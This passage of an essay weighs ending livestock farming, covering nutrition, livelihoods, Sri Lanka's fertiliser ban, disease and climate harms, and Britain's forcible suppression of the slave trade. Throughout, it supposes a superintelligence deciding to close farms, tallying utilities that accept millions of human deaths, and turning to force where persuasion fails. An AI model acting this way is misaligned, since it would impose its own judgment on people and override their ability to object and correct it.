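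Faunalytics' *A More Plant-Based World Would Reshape Agricultural Work* reports that conservation work on the freed land could employ 10 to 40 per cent of displaced farm workers, at a cost of about 0.1 per cent of the world's income. Even a milder shift towards mostly plant-based diets, which Matthew Gibson and colleagues modelled, would affect millions of producers (Hansen and Wu, 2026). Gibson thinks governments should therefore plan the change rather than avoid it.

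### Feeding people in rich countries

Livestock supply about 17 per cent of the world's calories and 33 per cent of its protein, or 11 and 21 per cent by another estimate that *Improving Human Diets and Welfare through Using Herbivore-Based Foods* cites. Farmers feed livestock about a third of the world's cereals, roughly 750 million tonnes by 2010 figures. Shared among eight billion people, that grain would give each person about 250 grams a day, or 850 calories, compared with the 300 to 500 that livestock provide. It would also supply roughly as much protein as livestock do, though of lower quality. The world would therefore have enough calories without livestock if the grain reached the people who needed it, but vitamins and minerals would be harder to replace.

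*Nutritional and greenhouse gas impacts of removing animals from US agriculture* (White and Hall, 2017) is the best-known model of a country without farm animals. Animal foods supplied 24 per cent of the energy in the American food supply, 48 per cent of the protein, about three quarters of the calcium and all the vitamin B12. White and Hall took American production in 2013, removed every farmed animal and gave the feed grain to people. They switched land used for hay and silage to food crops in the same proportions as existing cropland, so most of the extra food was maize and soya. They then used a computer to search for the cheapest diet that met people's needs from the available food.

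In White and Hall's model of United States agriculture without animals, the country produced 23 per cent more food, but people's diets were worse. The diets contained 230 per cent of the energy people need, compared with 145 per cent in the model with animals, yet lacked enough calcium, vitamins A and B12 and three fatty acids. White and Hall concluded that such diets could not sustain the population without supplements.

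TABLE, a platform for debates about food, summarises three critical letters that followed. Emery objected that farmers would not keep growing feed maize once the cattle had gone. Springmann and colleagues pointed out that the model had people eating over 4,700 calories a day, and argued that realistic plant-based diets can supply the missing nutrients that people need. Van Meerbeek and Svenning thought the paper confused the debate by ignoring the benefits of eating more plants. White and Hall replied that fruit and vegetables are risky crops, and that they had asked what would happen if the supply changed first and diets had to follow.

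The critics are right about a planned transition. White and Hall's assumption is more realistic for a sudden one, because the first harvest after a surprise ban would be mostly maize and soya. But their result still depends on ruling out supplements. Manufacturers already make B12 cheaply with bacteria, and by White and Hall's accounting, Americans now get only 60 per cent of the calcium and 15 per cent of the vitamin D they need from food.

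Newer modelling studies find that diets can stay adequate with much less animal food, but they differ on how much must remain. *Environmental pressures and pesticide exposure*, which uses the diets of 29,413 French adults, finds that plants could supply up to 95 per cent of energy, up from 64 per cent, without harming nutrition. People would have to eat nearly six times as much soya and four times as many beans and lentils. *Circular food system approaches can support current European protein intake levels* describes a model that cuts animal protein in steps from 60 per cent of all protein to none. Diets became inadequate below about 18 grams of animal protein a day. *Multi-objective optimization of national dietary guidelines* reports cuts in animal products of 28 to 62 per cent. Animals still supplied about a third of protein, mainly because their products provide B12 and vitamin A.

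An adult in a rich country could fill most of these nutritional gaps with fortified food and supplements. The change would be unwelcome, and some people would manage it badly, but few would become seriously ill if shops stocked the supplements from the first day.

### Small children and pregnant women in poor countries

Toddlers have small stomachs and grow fast, so their food has to be dense in nutrients. Poor families often live on maize, rice or cassava, which are low in iron, zinc, vitamin A and B12. FAO counts animal foods among the best sources of these nutrients for young children and for women who are pregnant or breastfeeding. *Nutritional implications of alternative proteins* lists pregnant women, children and the elderly as most at risk of deficiencies. Food companies can fortify what they sell, but that doesn't help families who grind their own maize.

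In Ecuador, Lora Iannotti and colleagues gave babies an egg a day for six months and cut stunting (being very short for one's age) by 47 per cent. A similar trial in Malawi found no overall effect on growth, perhaps because many of the babies already ate fish. These trials suggest that losing eggs and milk would do the most damage where children have no other nutrient-rich food.

Supplements could in principle replace much of the nutrition people get from animal foods, but someone has to deliver them every week to villages that may not have a clinic. A superintelligence might be extremely good at that, in which case it should have the deliveries running before it closes any farm.

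### Manure, oxen and savings

Small farms use animals for more than food. The World Bank calls manure a critical source of natural fertiliser, and oxen plough and haul for people who can't afford a tractor. American livestock return about 4 million tonnes of nitrogen a year to cropland, according to White and Hall. An American farmer could buy fertiliser to replace the manure, but a farmer in Malawi who uses manure because bagged fertiliser costs too much would harvest less.

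Even a ban that covered only animals raised for food could affect farmers who plough with oxen. Oxen come from cows, and cows that calve give milk and produce more young than a farmer needs for ploughing. Unless the law let people use the milk and surplus animals, ploughing with oxen would get much more expensive.

Livestock are also a form of savings. ILRI describes animals as the savings accounts and insurance policies of 1.7 billion people, who sell a goat when a child falls ill or the rains fail. Baltenweck notes that animals are often the only productive asset women are allowed to own and manage. A phase-out announced in advance could destroy these savings before any animals were taken, because everyone would try to sell at once and nobody would want to buy an animal they would soon lose.

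### Religion and custom

Some animal products have no accepted substitute. Scribes write Torah scrolls on parchment made from the skin of a kosher animal, and many Hindu temples offer milk and ghee. Among the Nuer and Dinka of South Sudan, marriage traditionally involves giving cattle to the bride's family, which helps establish kinship. UNESCO has recognised the seasonal movement of herds in Europe, called transhumance, as part of humanity's cultural heritage. Livestock breeds would also disappear if people stopped keeping them.

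The loss of rites that depend on livestock is hard to quantify. Money doesn't replace a rite, and a slow phase-out only spreads the loss over more years. An exemption would prevent the loss and harm few animals, since most of these rites need only a few.

### Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban

No country has ended livestock farming, so there is no direct evidence of what a sudden end would do. The closest measured case may be Sri Lanka's sudden ban on another basic part of its food system.

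On 22 April 2021 President Gotabaya Rajapaksa of Sri Lanka announced a ban on importing synthetic fertilisers and pesticides, which became law and took effect on 6 May. The official reason was health, especially a kidney disease common among farmers, but the country was also short of foreign currency and spent about $400 million a year on fertiliser. According to Drechsel, Madhuwanthi and colleagues (2025), in *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution*, the government had planned a gradual change. Months earlier, the agriculture minister had repeated a plan to raise the use of organic fertiliser by up to 30 per cent over three years.

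Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes (2023), in *Fertilizer Import Bans, Agricultural Exports, and Welfare*, used customs records and satellite images to measure the effects of Sri Lanka's ban on fertiliser imports. Fertiliser imports fell by 99 per cent within four months. Rice yields fell by 32 per cent, although farmers planted as much land as before. They estimate that the ban cost farmers 4 to 8 per cent of their income and the average Sri Lankan 1.5 per cent. In their economic model, higher fertiliser prices reduce no crop's yield by more than 14 per cent, so fuel shortages and other problems may explain part of the drop in rice yields.

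Sri Lanka usually grew its own rice, but in 2021, the year it banned imports of chemical fertiliser, it imported 147,091 tonnes, up from 15,770 the year before, Global Press Journal reports. By January 2022 rice cost over 50 per cent more than a year earlier. FAO's *Record prices constrain households' access to main staple foods* (2022) attributes this mainly to the falling currency, and also to worries about the coming harvest. In August 2022 food prices were nearly 94 per cent higher than a year before, and about 6.3 million people, 30 per cent of the population, were short of food, according to the WFP's *Food crisis in Sri Lanka likely to worsen amid poor agricultural production*. The ban made an existing economic crisis worse, but it didn't cause all of the price rises and food shortages.

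After protests by farmers and tea planters, the government lifted the ban on 24 November, seven months after announcing it. The damage outlasted the ban because the country could no longer pay for enough fertiliser and world prices had soared. The FAO still forecast a 2023 rice crop 14 per cent below the five-year average.

A slower ban might have failed too. Drechsel and colleagues added up all the compost, manure, straw and treated sewage the country could collect, even after several years of investment, and found that it would not supply enough nitrogen for the rice crop alone. Extra time helps only if a substitute exists. People could replace the calories in meat with the grain already grown for feed, but herders on dry land may have no substitute even with twenty years' notice.

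Sri Lanka's government backed down because farmers could protest and it had to listen. A superintelligence that ignored protest would need another way to notice its mistakes.

### An immediate end, ten years or twenty

In practice, an immediate end would be a ban on breeding. Chicken sheds would empty in about nine weeks, counting the eggs already in incubators, while dairy herds would take years to die out naturally. The comparison below treats the end as instant, uses the units of the earlier sum and makes these assumptions:

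- **Animals.** Numbers fall evenly to zero, so on average half the animals remain during a phase-out. The 23 billion on factory farms suffer 382 million units of harm a year at the median weight. The other 8 billion land animals count as zero.
- **The poorest.** If their animals went at once, the 330 million poorest dependants would each be worse off by 0.1 for ten years, and one in a hundred would die, losing 12 units.
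- **Other dependants.** Another 1.4 billion people would lose 0.1 units each on average, since most have other income.
- **Notice.** With working lives of forty years, a quarter of workers would retire during a ten-year phase-out and half during a twenty-year one. Having notice halves the loss for everyone else.

The last assumption overstates the benefit of delay, because advance notice helps herders little. The bottom row shows a different plan, which would close only factory farms over two years and pay the people who lose their work. The estimate assumes that these people hold all 106 million jobs, which is almost certainly too many, that each would lose 0.5 units without payment, and that payment would halve the loss.

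| Plan | Animal-years left on factory farms | Harm to those animals | Cost to people who lived off animals | Gain people keep from eating them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All livestock, at once | 0 | 0 | 510 million | 0 |
| All livestock, over 10 years | 115 billion | 1.9 billion | 190 million | 400 million |
| All livestock, over 20 years | 230 billion | 3.8 billion | 130 million | 800 million |
| Factory farms only, over 2 years, with payments | 23 billion | 380 million | 25 million | 80 million |

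Counting animals outside factory farms as well, the ten-year phase-out leaves 155 billion animal-years and the twenty-year one leaves 310 billion.

Compared with an immediate end, a ten-year phase-out would spare people 320 million units of hardship and give them 400 million more units of benefit from their food, but it would add 1.9 billion units of harm to animals. Extending it to twenty years would double the added harm to animals and spare people only about 60 million more units of hardship. An AI that added everything up at the median weight would therefore choose the immediate end over either phase-out, even though the total includes more than three million human deaths. It would choose the ten-year phase-out only if a chicken's weight were below about 0.12. Anyone who thinks a child's death can't be weighed against the suffering of hens would reject the immediate end whatever the totals.

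The plan in the bottom row does better than all three because factory farms account for nearly all the measured suffering but almost none of the worst human losses. Closing those farms at once would score even higher, but the calculation leaves out the disruption to everyone else's food supply. Two years would give farmers time to replant and manufacturers time to make enough B12. The delay is justified, despite the extra animal suffering, if a sudden closure would leave the average person worse off by about 0.04 for a year.

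None of the rows includes fish, or the disease and climate damage that livestock farming causes, which would favour speed.

### Exemptions and payments

Pastoralists herd just over a billion animals by FAO's count, about 3 per cent of all living farmed land animals. Exempting them would spare most of the people who have no alternative to livestock. Exempting small household herds and flocks would protect the manure, oxen and savings of mixed farms. Together, the two exemptions would leave up to 8 billion animals in farming.

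The urban poor would need a different exemption, because the cheapest eggs in a city like Lagos often come from caged hens. Poorer countries have roughly 100 million births a year, so at any time they have about 150 million children aged six months to two years and 75 million pregnant women. Giving each of them an egg a day would take around 275 million hens, under 4 per cent of the world's laying flock. Those hens could live in barns without cages, and the exemption could end once fortified food reliably reached the same people.

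Payments suit workers and growers better than herders. White and Hall count 1.6 million Americans working in animal agriculture. Paying each of them $50,000 a year for three years would cost $240 billion, under 1 per cent of one year's national income. Vittis and colleagues estimate that plant-based diets would cut farm labour costs worldwide by 0.2 to 0.6 per cent of world income a year. That figure already subtracts the new jobs, so replacing the lost wages in full would cost somewhat more. Dutch and Danish taxpayers already pay some farmers to give up livestock or land.

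Exemptions would also be easy to abuse. If the limit were 50 hens per household, the owner of a shed holding 30,000 hens could register them to 600 neighbours. Inspectors would have to check how the birds lived as well as who owned them, but many of the countries with the most smallholders have hardly any inspectors.

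## The harm animal farming does to people

Ending livestock farming would do people a great deal of harm, but so does continuing it. Livestock farms spread disease, pollute air and water, and warm the climate, so even someone who is certain that chickens feel nothing has reasons to restrict these farms.

### New infectious diseases

Most flu viruses do little harm to the wild ducks that carry them. A strain that kills its host within a day rarely reaches another bird in the wild, but in a shed of 30,000 chickens the next host is a few centimetres away. *Integrating animal welfare into the WHO pandemic treaty* cites 39 occasions on which a mild strain became highly lethal, mostly on commercial poultry farms in rich countries.

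Clearing forest is another way diseases can reach humans, because it brings people and livestock close to wild animals and their viruses. *Understanding the relative risks of zoonosis emergence* (Bartlett, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) attributes 41 per cent of tropical deforestation between 2005 and 2013 to new pasture for beef.

The H5N1 strain of bird flu has reached cattle. Since 2024, American officials have found it in more than 1,200 dairy herds in 22 states, including 146 this year (Hassanein, 2026, *New bird flu cases appear in dairy herds*). Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026), which reproduces figures from the European Union's disease agency, counts 76 human cases in the United States since April 2024. Of those infected, 46 had been around dairy cattle and 24 around infected poultry farms. Three have died, including a Washington State dairy worker in November.

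CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Update* (2026) rates the risk to the American public as low because no one in the US is known to have passed the virus to another person. But the United Farm Workers union thinks officials are missing cases, partly because immigration raids keep workers away from health services. *Bird flu outbreak raises pandemic concerns as virus spreads across US farms* (Gray, 2026) reports that health experts also worry that bird flu and seasonal flu circulating together could produce a virus that spreads between people.

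Closing farms would remove the main way people catch H5N1, since 70 of the 76 American cases involved dairy or poultry farms. It wouldn't get rid of the virus now, because wild birds also carry it. WOAH's *High Pathogenicity Avian Influenza (HPAI) Situation Report 88* (2026) lists 7,860 outbreaks in wild birds in the year to September 2026, four times as many as the year before.

There is no good estimate of livestock's share of pandemic risk. In 2018 the economists Victoria Fan, Dean Jamison and Lawrence Summers estimated that flu pandemics kill an average of about 720,000 people a year, counting the many years without a pandemic. Some of those pandemics would start in farm animals, as the 2009 swine flu did in pigs, but others might not.

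Researchers also disagree about which farms are more dangerous. Bartlett and colleagues compare low-yield and high-yield farming that produces the same amount of food. Low-yield farms need more animals, workers and land, and their animals mix more with wildlife, so a new virus is more likely to get in. High-yield farms are better at keeping viruses out, but a virus that gets in may spread faster through crowded, genetically similar animals. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say which system is safer. *Mitigating Zoonotic Risks in Intensive Farming* is more pessimistic about indoor farms, because viruses still arrive with staff, vets, lorries, air and water.

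In *The infectious disease trap of animal agriculture*, Hayek (2022) calls this choice between more land and more confinement a trap. To avoid it, he proposes eating fewer animal products, protecting forests and improving the least productive grazing without confining the animals.

### Antibiotic resistance

Each dose of an antibiotic kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Farmers give antibiotics to whole flocks and herds, often to prevent disease in crowded sheds or to speed growth. Resistant bacteria then reach people through meat, manure, water and farm workers. Thomas Van Boeckel and colleagues estimated in 2019 that farm animals receive 73 per cent of all antimicrobials sold. Hayek reports that pigs and chickens on intensive farms get more than three times as much as cattle.

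Researchers forecast that antibiotic-resistant infections will directly cause 1.91 million deaths a year by 2050. The share caused by farming is unknown but probably a minority, because many of the deadliest resistant infections spread in hospitals. The link between antibiotic use on farms and resistance in people is well established. After China banned the antibiotic colistin as a growth promoter for livestock in 2017, resistance to it fell sharply in both pigs and people.

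### Greenhouse gases, land and water

Cattle and sheep belch methane, manure and fertiliser give off nitrous oxide, and clearing forest for pasture or feed releases carbon dioxide. The FAO estimated livestock's share of human emissions at 18 per cent in 2006, 14.5 per cent in 2013 and about 12 per cent (6.2 billion tonnes a year) in 2023. Xiaoming Xu and colleagues estimated about 20 per cent in 2021. Robert Goodland and Jeff Anhang estimated 51 per cent in a 2009 article, partly because they counted the carbon dioxide animals breathe out. Most researchers leave this out because the carbon came from plants that had recently taken it from the air.

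Most of the remaining gap comes from decisions about what to count. Over a century, a tonne of methane warms the planet about 27 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide, but over twenty years the figure is about 80. Methane makes up roughly half of the FAO's total, so using the shorter period would double that total. Studies also differ on how much deforestation to blame on livestock. The FAO doesn't count the carbon that forests would absorb if they grew back on farmland, which Hayek puts at 5 to 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if the world ate far less meat. Counting that would also roughly double the FAO's total, or more than double it.

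van Greevenbroek, Davis and Caldeira (2026), in *Reducing health and climate impacts of the global food system*, built a model of food production in 750 regions, and found that nearly all the uncertainty in its emissions came from land use.

Converting emissions into deaths adds more uncertainty. In 2021 Daniel Bressler estimated one extra death from heat by 2100 for every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide, assuming the world does little to cut emissions. At that rate, a year of livestock emissions would cause about 1.4 million deaths. His lowest estimate is below zero, because milder winters could save more people than hotter summers kill.

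According to Bartlett and colleagues, livestock and their feed take up 77 per cent of farmland, or 39 per cent of the world's habitable land. They also account for about 29 per cent of farming's water use. Most of that is rain falling on pasture and crops, which nobody else could easily have used, but in some dry places the water use matters a great deal. Hay and other cattle feed, for example, take almost half of the water that people consume from the Colorado River.

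### Air and water pollution

Ammonia from manure reacts with gases from traffic and industry to form fine particles that damage the heart and lungs. Marco Springmann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that if the world ate less or no animal food, air pollution would cause 108,000 to 236,000 fewer deaths a year. The highest figure is for a vegan world. About half of the prevented deaths would be in East Asia.

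Manure and fertiliser also wash nitrate into rivers and wells. Danish researchers who followed 2.7 million adults found that those with the most nitrate in their drinking water had about a sixth more bowel cancer than those with the least, even at levels well below the legal limit. The evidence from other studies is less clear, and there is no reliable worldwide estimate of the harm.

### Slaughterhouse workers

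Slaughterhouse workers repeat the same cuts thousands of times a shift, in the cold, on fast lines and with sharp knives. In a 2025 study for the US Department of Agriculture, researchers judged 81 per cent of the poultry workers they assessed to be at high risk of muscle and joint injuries.

Distress is harder to measure. Jessica Slade and Emma Alleyne's review of 14 studies found more depression and anxiety among slaughterhouse workers than in comparison groups. Poverty and insecure migration status might explain some of the difference, since people with other options tend to avoid these jobs.

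### Diet-related disease

Springmann and colleagues estimated in 2016 that 5.1 million fewer people would die in 2050 if everyone followed standard dietary guidelines, and 8.1 million fewer if everyone were vegan. They attributed more than half of the 5.1 million to eating less red meat. The EAT-Lancet Commission, an international group of scientists, estimated in 2025 that its recommended diet would prevent about 15 million early deaths a year. That diet allows up to about 200 grams of red meat and 400 grams of poultry a week, as well as fish, eggs and milk.

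Some critics say the diet is short of nutrients. Ty Beal and colleagues calculated in 2023 that the earlier version of the commission's diet provided too little iron, zinc, calcium and vitamin B12. Others doubt the death counts, which rely mostly on studies of what people choose to eat. People who eat a lot of red meat also tend to smoke more and exercise less, and researchers can't fully correct for that. Alice Stanton and colleagues pointed out that the Global Burden of Disease project's estimate of deaths from unprocessed red meat rose from 25,000 a year in one edition to 896,000 in the next.

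The model by van Greevenbroek and colleagues suggests that meat accounts for a small part of the harm from unhealthy diets, which take 70 million years of life a year in the model. Raising the price of carbon from $5 to $500 a tonne, which greatly reduces red meat, saves only about 10 million of those years. Most of the remaining loss is due to other things, above all too little fruit and vegetables.

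### Adding up the harms

On the scale used earlier, each death is a loss of 4 units if it takes away 20 years of life at 0.2 above neutral. The table's figures are deliberately too high because they include every flu pandemic, resistant infection and unhealthy diet in the model, as if livestock caused them all.

| Harm | Figure used | Units a year | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu pandemics | 720,000 deaths | 2.9 million | Everyone |
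| Antibiotic resistance | 1.91 million deaths | 7.6 million | Anyone who gets an infection |
| Climate | 1.4 million deaths | 5.6 million | Mostly future people in hot countries |
| Air pollution | 236,000 deaths | 0.9 million | People downwind |
| Diet | 70 million years of life | 14 million | The eaters themselves |
| Total | | 31 million | |

This total is well under the 80 million units people were assumed to gain from eating animal products. The table leaves out illness, failed harvests and workers' distress, but doubling the total to allow for them would still leave it below 80 million. Using the EAT-Lancet figure for diet would bring the total to 77 million, though part of that benefit comes from eating more nuts, fruit and whole grains, which meat-eaters can do too. Making both adjustments would bring the total above 80 million, so the result isn't certain.

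At the median weight, the human total is also only a twelfth of the 382 million units of harm to factory-farmed land animals. The two are equal when a chicken's weight is about 0.03. For someone who weights animals by neuron count, the harm to people is about ten times the harm to chickens and is the main reason to restrict farming.

### Which restrictions these harms justify

Abolition is hard to defend on human grounds because each harm has a cheaper remedy. Van Greevenbroek and colleagues modelled the best food system when a year of life is valued at $5,000 and a tonne of carbon dioxide is priced at $50. Years lost to bad diets fell by 62 per cent, and the system's net emissions fell from 5.5 billion tonnes to slightly below zero. Pasture shrank by only 29 per cent and cropland by 1 per cent. The emissions result relies on forest growing back on abandoned land, and the changes would be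 much harder to achieve politically than to model, but a world that cared only about people would evidently keep a lot of livestock.

A tax on emissions is the most natural measure, since warming harms people other than those who buy the beef. Based on Joseph Poore and Thomas Nemecek's average emissions figures, a tax of $50 a tonne would add about $5 to the price of a kilogram of beef from a beef herd and 50 cents to a kilogram of chicken.

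Antibiotic limits are also easy to justify and have worked in some places. The European Union banned antibiotics as growth promoters in 2006 and most routine preventive use in 2022, and antibiotic sales for farm animals there have roughly halved since 2011. Limits on crowding would make it easier for farmers to manage without the drugs. But Hayek cites an estimate that moving American meat chickens from sheds to pasture would take 44 to 60 per cent more land, so the case for roomier sheds is stronger than that for pasture.

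The harm from diet is the largest in the table, but it justifies the least force. People who eat too much bacon mostly harm themselves, and Mill's harm principle doesn't allow coercion to prevent that. The principle still leaves room for clear labels, better school meals and an end to subsidies for red meat in rich countries, but it gives very little support for a ban.

### When a pandemic would justify emergency force

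Governments already use force against farms when disease breaks out. *Avian Influenza (Bird Flu) in the United States* (Kuiken and Sheikh, 2025) lists killing infected animals among the standard responses. *United States Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza Update* (Antognoli, 2026) counts 212 million birds affected in the United States since February 2022, and dvm360 notes that the national total includes birds killed to stop the spread.

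Officials can order the killing of far more animals than those in infected flocks. When H5N1 first infected people, in Hong Kong in 1997, it killed six of the 18 who caught it. The government had about 1.5 million birds killed within days, on healthy farms as well as infected ones, and the human cases stopped. Malaysia's army helped kill around a million pigs in 1999 to end an outbreak of Nipah virus that had killed over 100 people. Denmark killed its farmed mink in 2020 because of a mutated coronavirus.

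This argument doesn't depend on the animals' interests or on farmers having done anything wrong. A pandemic that killed 20 million people, roughly as many as Covid-19, would cause a loss of 80 million units, the same as the world's assumed gain from a year of eating animal products. A shutdown that was certain to prevent it would justify going without animal products for up to about a year, and one with a 5 per cent chance of preventing it would justify about 18 days. Both periods would be longer if the loss included lockdowns and lost schooling.

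H5N1 has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections worldwide. A strain that spread easily among people and was a tenth as lethal could kill 100 million, and preventing that would be worth about five years. In such an emergency, police could reasonably seize birds from people who hid them, and even from poor households, as long as officials brought replacement food.

Killing flocks helps most before a virus spreads between people, but at that point nobody knows whether it will. Forced culling also ends when the danger does. Hong Kong, for example, was importing chickens again by February 1998.

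### Where the human case and the animal case conflict

Both cases support keeping fewer pigs and chickens in crowded sheds, using fewer antibiotics and producing less manure. They differ on what should replace this kind of farming, and on cattle.

| Measure | Effect on people | Effect on animals |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on emissions | Less warming, mostly from smaller cattle herds | Worse if people switch to chicken or fish |
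| Moving cattle from grass to richer feed | Less methane and more room for forest | Probably worse, with more cattle in feedlots |
| Limits on antibiotics | Slower resistance | Better if farmers reduce crowding, worse if sick animals go untreated |
| Keeping birds indoors during outbreaks | Fewer infections | Worse for free-range hens |
| Mass killing during outbreaks | Fewer infections | Often very painful, as when farmers kill a flock by overheating the shed |
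| Replacing red meat with fish | Probably healthier | Far more animals on farms |

Climate policy creates the sharpest conflict between protecting people and reducing animal suffering. Hayek notes that replacing beef with poultry would achieve most of the emissions cuts of giving up meat, and that Ethiopia's climate plan included moving 30 per cent of its beef production to poultry. That swap would make more animals suffer, and Hayek also worries about its effects on people, because it means more crowded birds and more antibiotics. Pandemic risk is therefore the human concern that fits best with counting animal suffering, though it also has the weakest numerical evidence.

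### Whether these reasons could persuade people

A superintelligence that wanted to avoid force might try to end animal farming by appealing only to people's own interests. There is some evidence that AI can change minds honestly. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that a short conversation with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory people believed reduced their belief in it by about 20 per cent, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

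Changing habits is harder. The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42 per cent in 1965 to under 12 per cent in 2022, but that took taxes and smoking bans as well as warnings, and the evidence that cigarettes harm health is far stronger than the evidence that chicken does. Most countries have tried little beyond advice on diet, as Hayek points out, so nobody knows how much a serious effort would achieve.

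Even if the AI fully informed everyone about how animal farming harms people, animal farming would continue. People would eat less beef, restrict antibiotics and plan for pandemics, but many would eat more chicken and fish. To talk them out of chicken on health grounds, the AI would have to overstate what is known about pandemics, which would be manipulation.

A superintelligence's own abilities would further weaken the case for ending animal farming for people's sake. Vaccines for dairy cattle are already in field trials, according to Hassanein, and a superintelligence could presumably develop better ones, along with new antibiotics and ways to stop cattle producing methane. Each of these would save people and remove a reason for them to give up meat, so the case for ending farming would have to rest more on the harm to animals.

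## How Britain suppressed the Atlantic slave trade by force

If honest argument would not persuade people to stop eating chicken, an AI set on ending animal farming would need another method. A powerful country has used force to end a cruel business that was lawful, profitable and common to several nations. Between 1807 and 1867, Britain suppressed the Atlantic slave trade, first on its own ships and then on those of other countries.

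Britain had a large economic stake in the slave trade. From 1791 to 1805 its ships carried 52 per cent of the Africans taken across the Atlantic, according to *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), by the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape. Sugar from its West Indian colonies, which depended on slave labour, was worth about 4 per cent of national income. The Act of 1807 banned British subjects from the trade but did not free people already enslaved in the colonies. Most British shipowners obeyed it, which the naval historian Andrew Lambert attributes to the other profitable trade open to them.

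### Patrols, treaties and courts

The Royal Navy's West Africa Squadron began patrolling the West African coast in 1808. While Britain was at war with France, it could search enemy ships freely. After 1815, international law protected foreign merchant ships from searches unless their governments agreed to them, so Britain negotiated treaties that let each country's navy stop the other's slave ships. Slave traders responded by changing flags, and many chose the American one because the United States refused mutual searches until 1862.

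Mixed courts, each with one British judge and one from the ship's country, tried captured ships. If the judges disagreed, an arbitrator from one of the two countries decided. According to Martinez, in *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law* (2008), the courts heard more than 600 cases and freed nearly 80,000 people. The court at Sierra Leone condemned 484 ships and released 29, which could sail on with any captives still aboard.

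The early treaties covered only ships with captives on board. A naval officer who found chains and a slave deck but no captives had to let the ship go. Spain agreed in 1835, and Portugal in 1842, that ships equipped for slaving could be seized even without captives on board.

Some officers attacked the trade on land. In 1840 Captain Joseph Denman went ashore at Gallinas, near Sierra Leone, to rescue a kidnapped woman and her baby. He persuaded the local chief to ban the trade, and together they burned the Spanish traders' storehouses. The trade there dropped steeply, but picked up again after a new foreign secretary circulated legal advice that such raids were unlawful. One of the traders sued Denman for £180,000, and Denman did not win the case until 1848.

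### Coercing Portugal and Brazil

When Portugal refused a stronger treaty, Parliament authorised the navy in 1839 to seize Portuguese slave ships anyway. The foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, privately wrote that if Portugal declared war, "so much the better", since several of its colonies would suit Britain. Portugal protested, but signed a new treaty in 1842 and began to prosecute some slave traders.

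Brazil agreed by treaty in 1826 to ban the slave trade and passed a law against it in 1831, but hardly enforced the law. *The gradual suppression of the slave trade in the 19th century* (Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory, 2024) describes how Brazilian officials constantly contested which ships Britain could search. In 1845 Brazil declared that the treaty had lapsed. The British Parliament responded with the Aberdeen Act, which let British courts condemn Brazilian slave ships without Brazil's consent.

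In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours, burned slave ships and sent men ashore. That September, Brazil passed a new law against the trade and this time enforced it. Cuba, the last big market, banned slave imports in 1867. Slavery remained legal in Brazil until 1888, so ending the trade by force did not free the people traders had already brought there.

### What suppression achieved and what it cost

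The West Africa Squadron captured 1,600 slave ships and freed 150,000 people between 1808 and 1860, according to Royal Museums Greenwich. Taylor (2024) puts the number freed at 160,000. More than 1,500 of the squadron's sailors died, mostly of disease. Kaufmann and Pape count about 5,000 British deaths, including soldiers and officials posted to West Africa.

Between 1811 and 1850 traders still shipped about 2.1 million people across the Atlantic, or about 525,000 a decade. That was roughly 14 for every person the navy freed.

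Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign cost Britain an average of 1.78 per cent of national income every year for sixty years. They add what Britain spent to what it would probably have earned by carrying on as before:

| Cost | Share of national income |
|---|---|
| Naval, legal and diplomatic effort | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost trade, shipping and customs revenue | 1.40% |
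| Dearer sugar for British shoppers | 0.24% |

They also list 0.17 per cent for lost exports to West Africa, but their total adds up only if that figure is left out, presumably because it overlaps with lost sales to slave traders.

The patrols took about 0.05 per cent of national income, as the historian Alan Lester points out, not the 2 per cent claimed by campaigners for a monument to the squadron. Nearly all the cost of suppressing the trade was income that Britain gave up, much of it profit from slavery. Policing the closure of farms might likewise cost far less than giving up what they produce.

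### Why Britain kept paying

Countries almost never pay this much to help foreigners, and Kaufmann and Pape think domestic politics explains why Britain did. Dissenters, Protestants such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists who worshipped outside the Church of England, formed the core of the antislavery movement. Many believed that God would punish England for slavery. They also saw the planters, the aristocracy and the official Church as one corrupt power that oppressed them at home too.

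The Dissenters never came close to a majority, but they succeeded through what Kaufmann and Pape call a "saintly logroll". In ordinary logrolling, two groups trade votes on each other's favourite issues. The Dissenters had little to trade because they were united only on slavery, but governments adopted their cause to gain legitimacy or stay in power. In 1807 abolition was a safer concession than political reform because most of the losses would fall overseas. After the Reform Act of 1832 gave more middle-class men the vote, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of the electorate, more than the usual gap between the two main parties. In 1841 they helped bring down a government that wanted to admit cheap slave-grown sugar.

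Other historians give more weight to imperial strategy and to the role of enslaved people. Robin Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, notes that British politicians in 1807 expected the US Congress to end slave imports and didn't want the Americans to get the moral credit. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, lists resistance by enslaved people among the causes of abolition. Economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan found that ideology mattered most in the parliamentary votes on whether to end the patrols. The economist Alex Tabarrok summarises their work in a Marginal Revolution post, *The British War on Slavery* (2025). These accounts are compatible, since politicians could have started the campaign for strategic reasons and voters' consciences could then have kept it going.

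### Buying out the slave owners

Britain ended slavery in its own colonies mostly by paying slave owners. The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 freed more than 800,000 people and gave their owners £20 million, about £25 for each person freed. That was about 5 per cent of a year's national income and 40 per cent of the government's annual revenue. The Treasury finished repaying the resulting debt in 2015.

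The people being freed received no compensation, and the Act made most of them work for their former owners as "apprentices" for five to seven years. Owners treated them no better than before, and campaigners complained that the country had paid to end slavery without ending it. After another wave of petitions, the government ended apprenticeship in 1838.

Tabarrok calls compensating slave owners the only practical and peaceful way to end slavery, though he says that in an ideal world the money would have gone to the slaves. Most abolitionists opposed compensating owners because they thought nobody could rightfully own a person. Compensation passed largely because Parliament was full of wealthy men who feared setting a precedent against private property.

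I think both sides were partly right. Paying the owners probably made abolition easier, but the planters were poorly placed to refuse it, since they had fewer than twenty firm supporters in the House of Commons by 1833. They received more than their political strength could have won, and part of their compensation came from the slaves' labour.

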